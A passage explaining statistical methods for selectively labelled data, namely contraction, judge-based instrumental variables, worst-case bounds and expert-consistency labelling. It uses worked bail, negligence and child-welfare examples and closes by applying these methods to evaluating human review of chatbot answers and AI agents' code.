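In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas to 758,027 bail decisions in New York City. In one simulation, an algorithm that jailed as many people as the judges did reduced crime by up to 24.7%. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the outcome the algorithm predicted, but violent and other crimes also fell. Kleinberg and colleagues report that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

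Both headline figures depend on unobserved outcomes, because an algorithm that jails the same number of people but chooses them differently has to release some whom the judges detained, and one that jails 41.9% fewer has to release many. Contraction avoids such cases, but a simulation of a new policy has to make assumptions about them. Kleinberg and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, among other methods, to check whether unrecorded information could explain their results.

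Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violence in particular or racial inequity. A judge who accepts more missed court dates to avoid jailing parents of small children would look worse than the algorithm without having made a mistake. But different priorities probably don't explain all of the judges' apparent mistakes. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same cases and found that at least 32% of the city's judges made decisions inconsistent with maximizing expected utility, as Courthouse News reports in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

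*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research article, describes judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it. The judges jailed 12% of the low-risk defendants the algorithm would have released, and they released 54% of the high-risk defendants it would have detained. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. Selective labels complicate this comparison too, because when a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the algorithm was right. The researchers therefore had to estimate its failure rate.

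### Using the difference between judges as an instrument

Contraction evaluates an existing algorithm, whereas Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use differences between judges to train a new algorithm. They treat the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether a label is seen but is otherwise unrelated to what the label would be.

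With two judges, the calculation is a subtraction followed by a division. Let F be the share of all a judge's defendants who go home and then miss court, and let G be the share who go home. Then

estimated failure rate = (F_lenient − F_strict) / (G_lenient − G_strict)

The general formula, for any number of judges and applied separately to people with the same recorded features X, is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(RY, Z | X) / Cov(R, Z | X)

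where Z is the judge. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would and more, the two-judge version gives the failure rate among the additional people. The method then assumes that this rate applies to everyone with the same record, including those whom both judges would detain.

The table tests that assumption on the earlier defendants with identical records, half of whom are safer and half riskier. Each judge decides 1,000 of their cases, and the defendants' true failure rate is 25%.

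| | Lenient judge adds equal numbers of each | Lenient judge adds mostly riskier people |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge releases | 300 safer, 200 riskier | 450 safer, 150 riskier |
| Of these, miss court | 110 | 105 |
| Lenient judge releases | 450 safer, 350 riskier | 480 safer, 420 riskier |
| Of these, miss court | 185 | 216 |
| Estimated failure rate | 25% | 37% |

In the left-hand column, 75 of the 300 additional people miss court, and the estimate is correct even though both judges favor safer defendants. In the right-hand column, 111 of the 300 miss court, and the estimate is 12 points too high.

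Chen and colleagues state several conditions for the method:

- The judges must differ in whom they release, even among people with the same record.
- The assignment must have nothing to do with unrecorded features or with the true outcome. Random assignment ensures this, unless the judge changes how defendants behave, for example by ordering some of them to check in every week.
- Every kind of defendant must have some chance of release.
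- Among people with the same record, the effect of the judge on the chance of release must be uncorrelated with risk.

The last condition fails in the right-hand column. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the other conditions hold, the formula is correct if and only if this one does too. They call the conditions for an exact answer "overly strong". The last condition is probably false in bail cases, because even strict judges release most people who seem safe, so the additional people a lenient judge releases are mainly riskier.

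### Judges who differ in skill or priorities

The subtraction is harder to interpret when the lenient judge detains some people whom the strict judge would release. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example from negligence cases, in which three judges each hear 1,000 cases and 600 of each judge's defendants were negligent. The most accurate judge finds 570 negligent and 20 careful defendants liable. The least accurate finds 330 negligent and 180 careful defendants liable. The more accurate judge finds more people liable overall, 59% compared with 51%, but is far less likely to find a careful defendant liable.

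If every finding of liability led to an inquiry that revealed the truth, the formula would estimate the share of negligent defendants as (0.57 − 0.33) / (0.59 − 0.51) = 3, or 300%, when the true figure is 60%. An analyst would notice that 300% is impossible, but smaller differences in skill could produce a wrong estimate that looked reasonable.

*Multi margin selection in leniency designs* points out that judges may also have different priorities, with one focusing on the seriousness of the charge and another on criminal history or behavior in court. Two such judges can release the same share of defendants but very different people. The formula would then divide by zero, even though the two judges together reveal more outcomes than either would alone.

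### When the data give only a range

Without the last condition, an analyst can still calculate worst-case bounds. Random assignment improves them, because every judge's defendants have the same true failure rate, apart from chance. Whatever that rate is, it has to fit the records of every judge:

lower limit = the largest share, for any judge, who go home and miss court

upper limit = 1 − the largest share, for any judge, who go home and return to court

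In the right-hand column of the table, the strict judge's records are consistent with any rate from 10.5% to 50.5%, and the lenient judge's with any rate from 21.6% to 31.6%. The second range lies inside the first, so it is also the combined range. It includes the true rate of 25% but not the 37% estimate, so an analyst who calculated both the combined range and the estimate would know that the condition for an exact answer had failed.

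A judge with poor judgement can narrow the range further by releasing many people whom the other judges would have detained, which shows whether they miss court. Suppose a third judge releases 350 safer people and all 500 riskier ones, and 235 of these 850 miss court. The lower limit then rises to 23.5%.

Chen and colleagues derive the tightest ranges that their assumptions allow and train a classifier that guards against the worst case within them. A range may be enough to make a decision. A court that detains only people with more than a 50% chance of missing court would release this group, whose range is 23.5% to 31.6%. With a threshold of 30%, which falls inside that range, the court would need more evidence.

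### Learning from cases where experts agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement between experts where weighting cannot make up for missing outcomes. If every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, no outcomes exist for those defendants, but the judges' agreement may itself be evidence about the missing outcomes. The researchers first train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. Where the model gives less than a 5% chance that the outcome will be seen, they accept the experts' prediction as the true label. They can then weight the remaining cases in the usual way.

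They tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children from 2010 to 2014. If a worker ordered an investigation, the records showed whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. If the worker did not order one, the outcome was missing.

On the real data, the method made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the data contained few reports that workers would almost certainly dismiss. It helped considerably on partly artificial data in which such reports were common, but the researchers had built those data so that every confident dismissal was correct, as the method assumes.

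The method goes wrong when experts share a bias. Suppose the judges detain all 200 defendants with a certain kind of record, though only 40 of them would have missed court. The method adds all 200 to the data as failures, so the model learns that such people always miss court, when the true rate is 20%. No released defendant has the same kind of record, so the data contain no outcomes that could correct the error. A model that extrapolated from other defendants might have come closer to the true rate.

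De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that agreement among experts may reflect shared errors, and that the observed data alone generally cannot show whether it does. They suggest checking how the method's decisions differ between demographic groups, but do not regard this check as conclusive.

Usually only one worker assesses each call, so in the 2021 paper De-Arteaga and colleagues infer whether others would agree. They measure how much each worker's past decisions affect the model's prediction of what a worker would do. They count a confident prediction as agreement if it depends on many workers' decisions, because one that depends on one or two workers may reflect only their habits. This helps distinguish personal habits from common ones, but a common habit can still be wrong.

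### Overseers who skip at different rates

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes selective labels as a central problem in evaluating AI systems that might support or replace human decision-makers. The same methods could probably help when people judge the output of AI systems, but this is an inference from work on courts, hospitals and child welfare. To use them, a company would assign items at random to overseers who skip at different rates, and record every skip.

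Suppose two annotators each get 1,000 chatbot answers that are hard to check, of which 400 are good. One judges 900 of them and finds 380 good. The other avoids answers that look wrong, judges only 400 and finds 240 good. Their approval rates are 42% and 60%. If skipping had nothing to do with quality, the two rates should be about the same, so the gap is a sign, which one annotator's judgements could not give, that weighting by difficulty will not work. The first annotator's records also limit the true share of good answers to between 38% and 48%, depending on how many of the 100 unjudged answers are good, which rules out the second annotator's 60%.

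This comparison assumes that both annotators apply the same standards. Courts can mostly take the equivalent assumption for granted, because a defendant either appears or does not, whichever judge released them. Annotators supply the labels themselves, so the second annotator might approve more answers because of lower standards. The company could give both annotators some of the same answers and compare their verdicts on those that both judged. Agreement would make different standards a less likely explanation, although the two might still disagree about answers that one of them skipped.

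Approving an AI agent's work is closer to granting bail. When programmers review an agent's code, the company learns whether a change breaks its product only if the reviewer approves it. If the company assigned changes to reviewers at random, it could use contraction to test an automated reviewer. The automated reviewer would start with the changes that the most lenient reviewer had approved and reject more of them until its approval rate matched a stricter reviewer's. The company would then compare how many of the remaining changes caused faults with how many of the stricter reviewer's approved changes did.

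Learning from agreement is less suitable for skipped items than for detentions, because an annotator who skips a long proof may have no opinion about it, while a judge who detains someone has usually predicted that they would cause trouble. If every annotator skips the same kind of answer, the company has learned that people do not want to judge it. Treating those answers as bad would teach the chatbot to avoid them.
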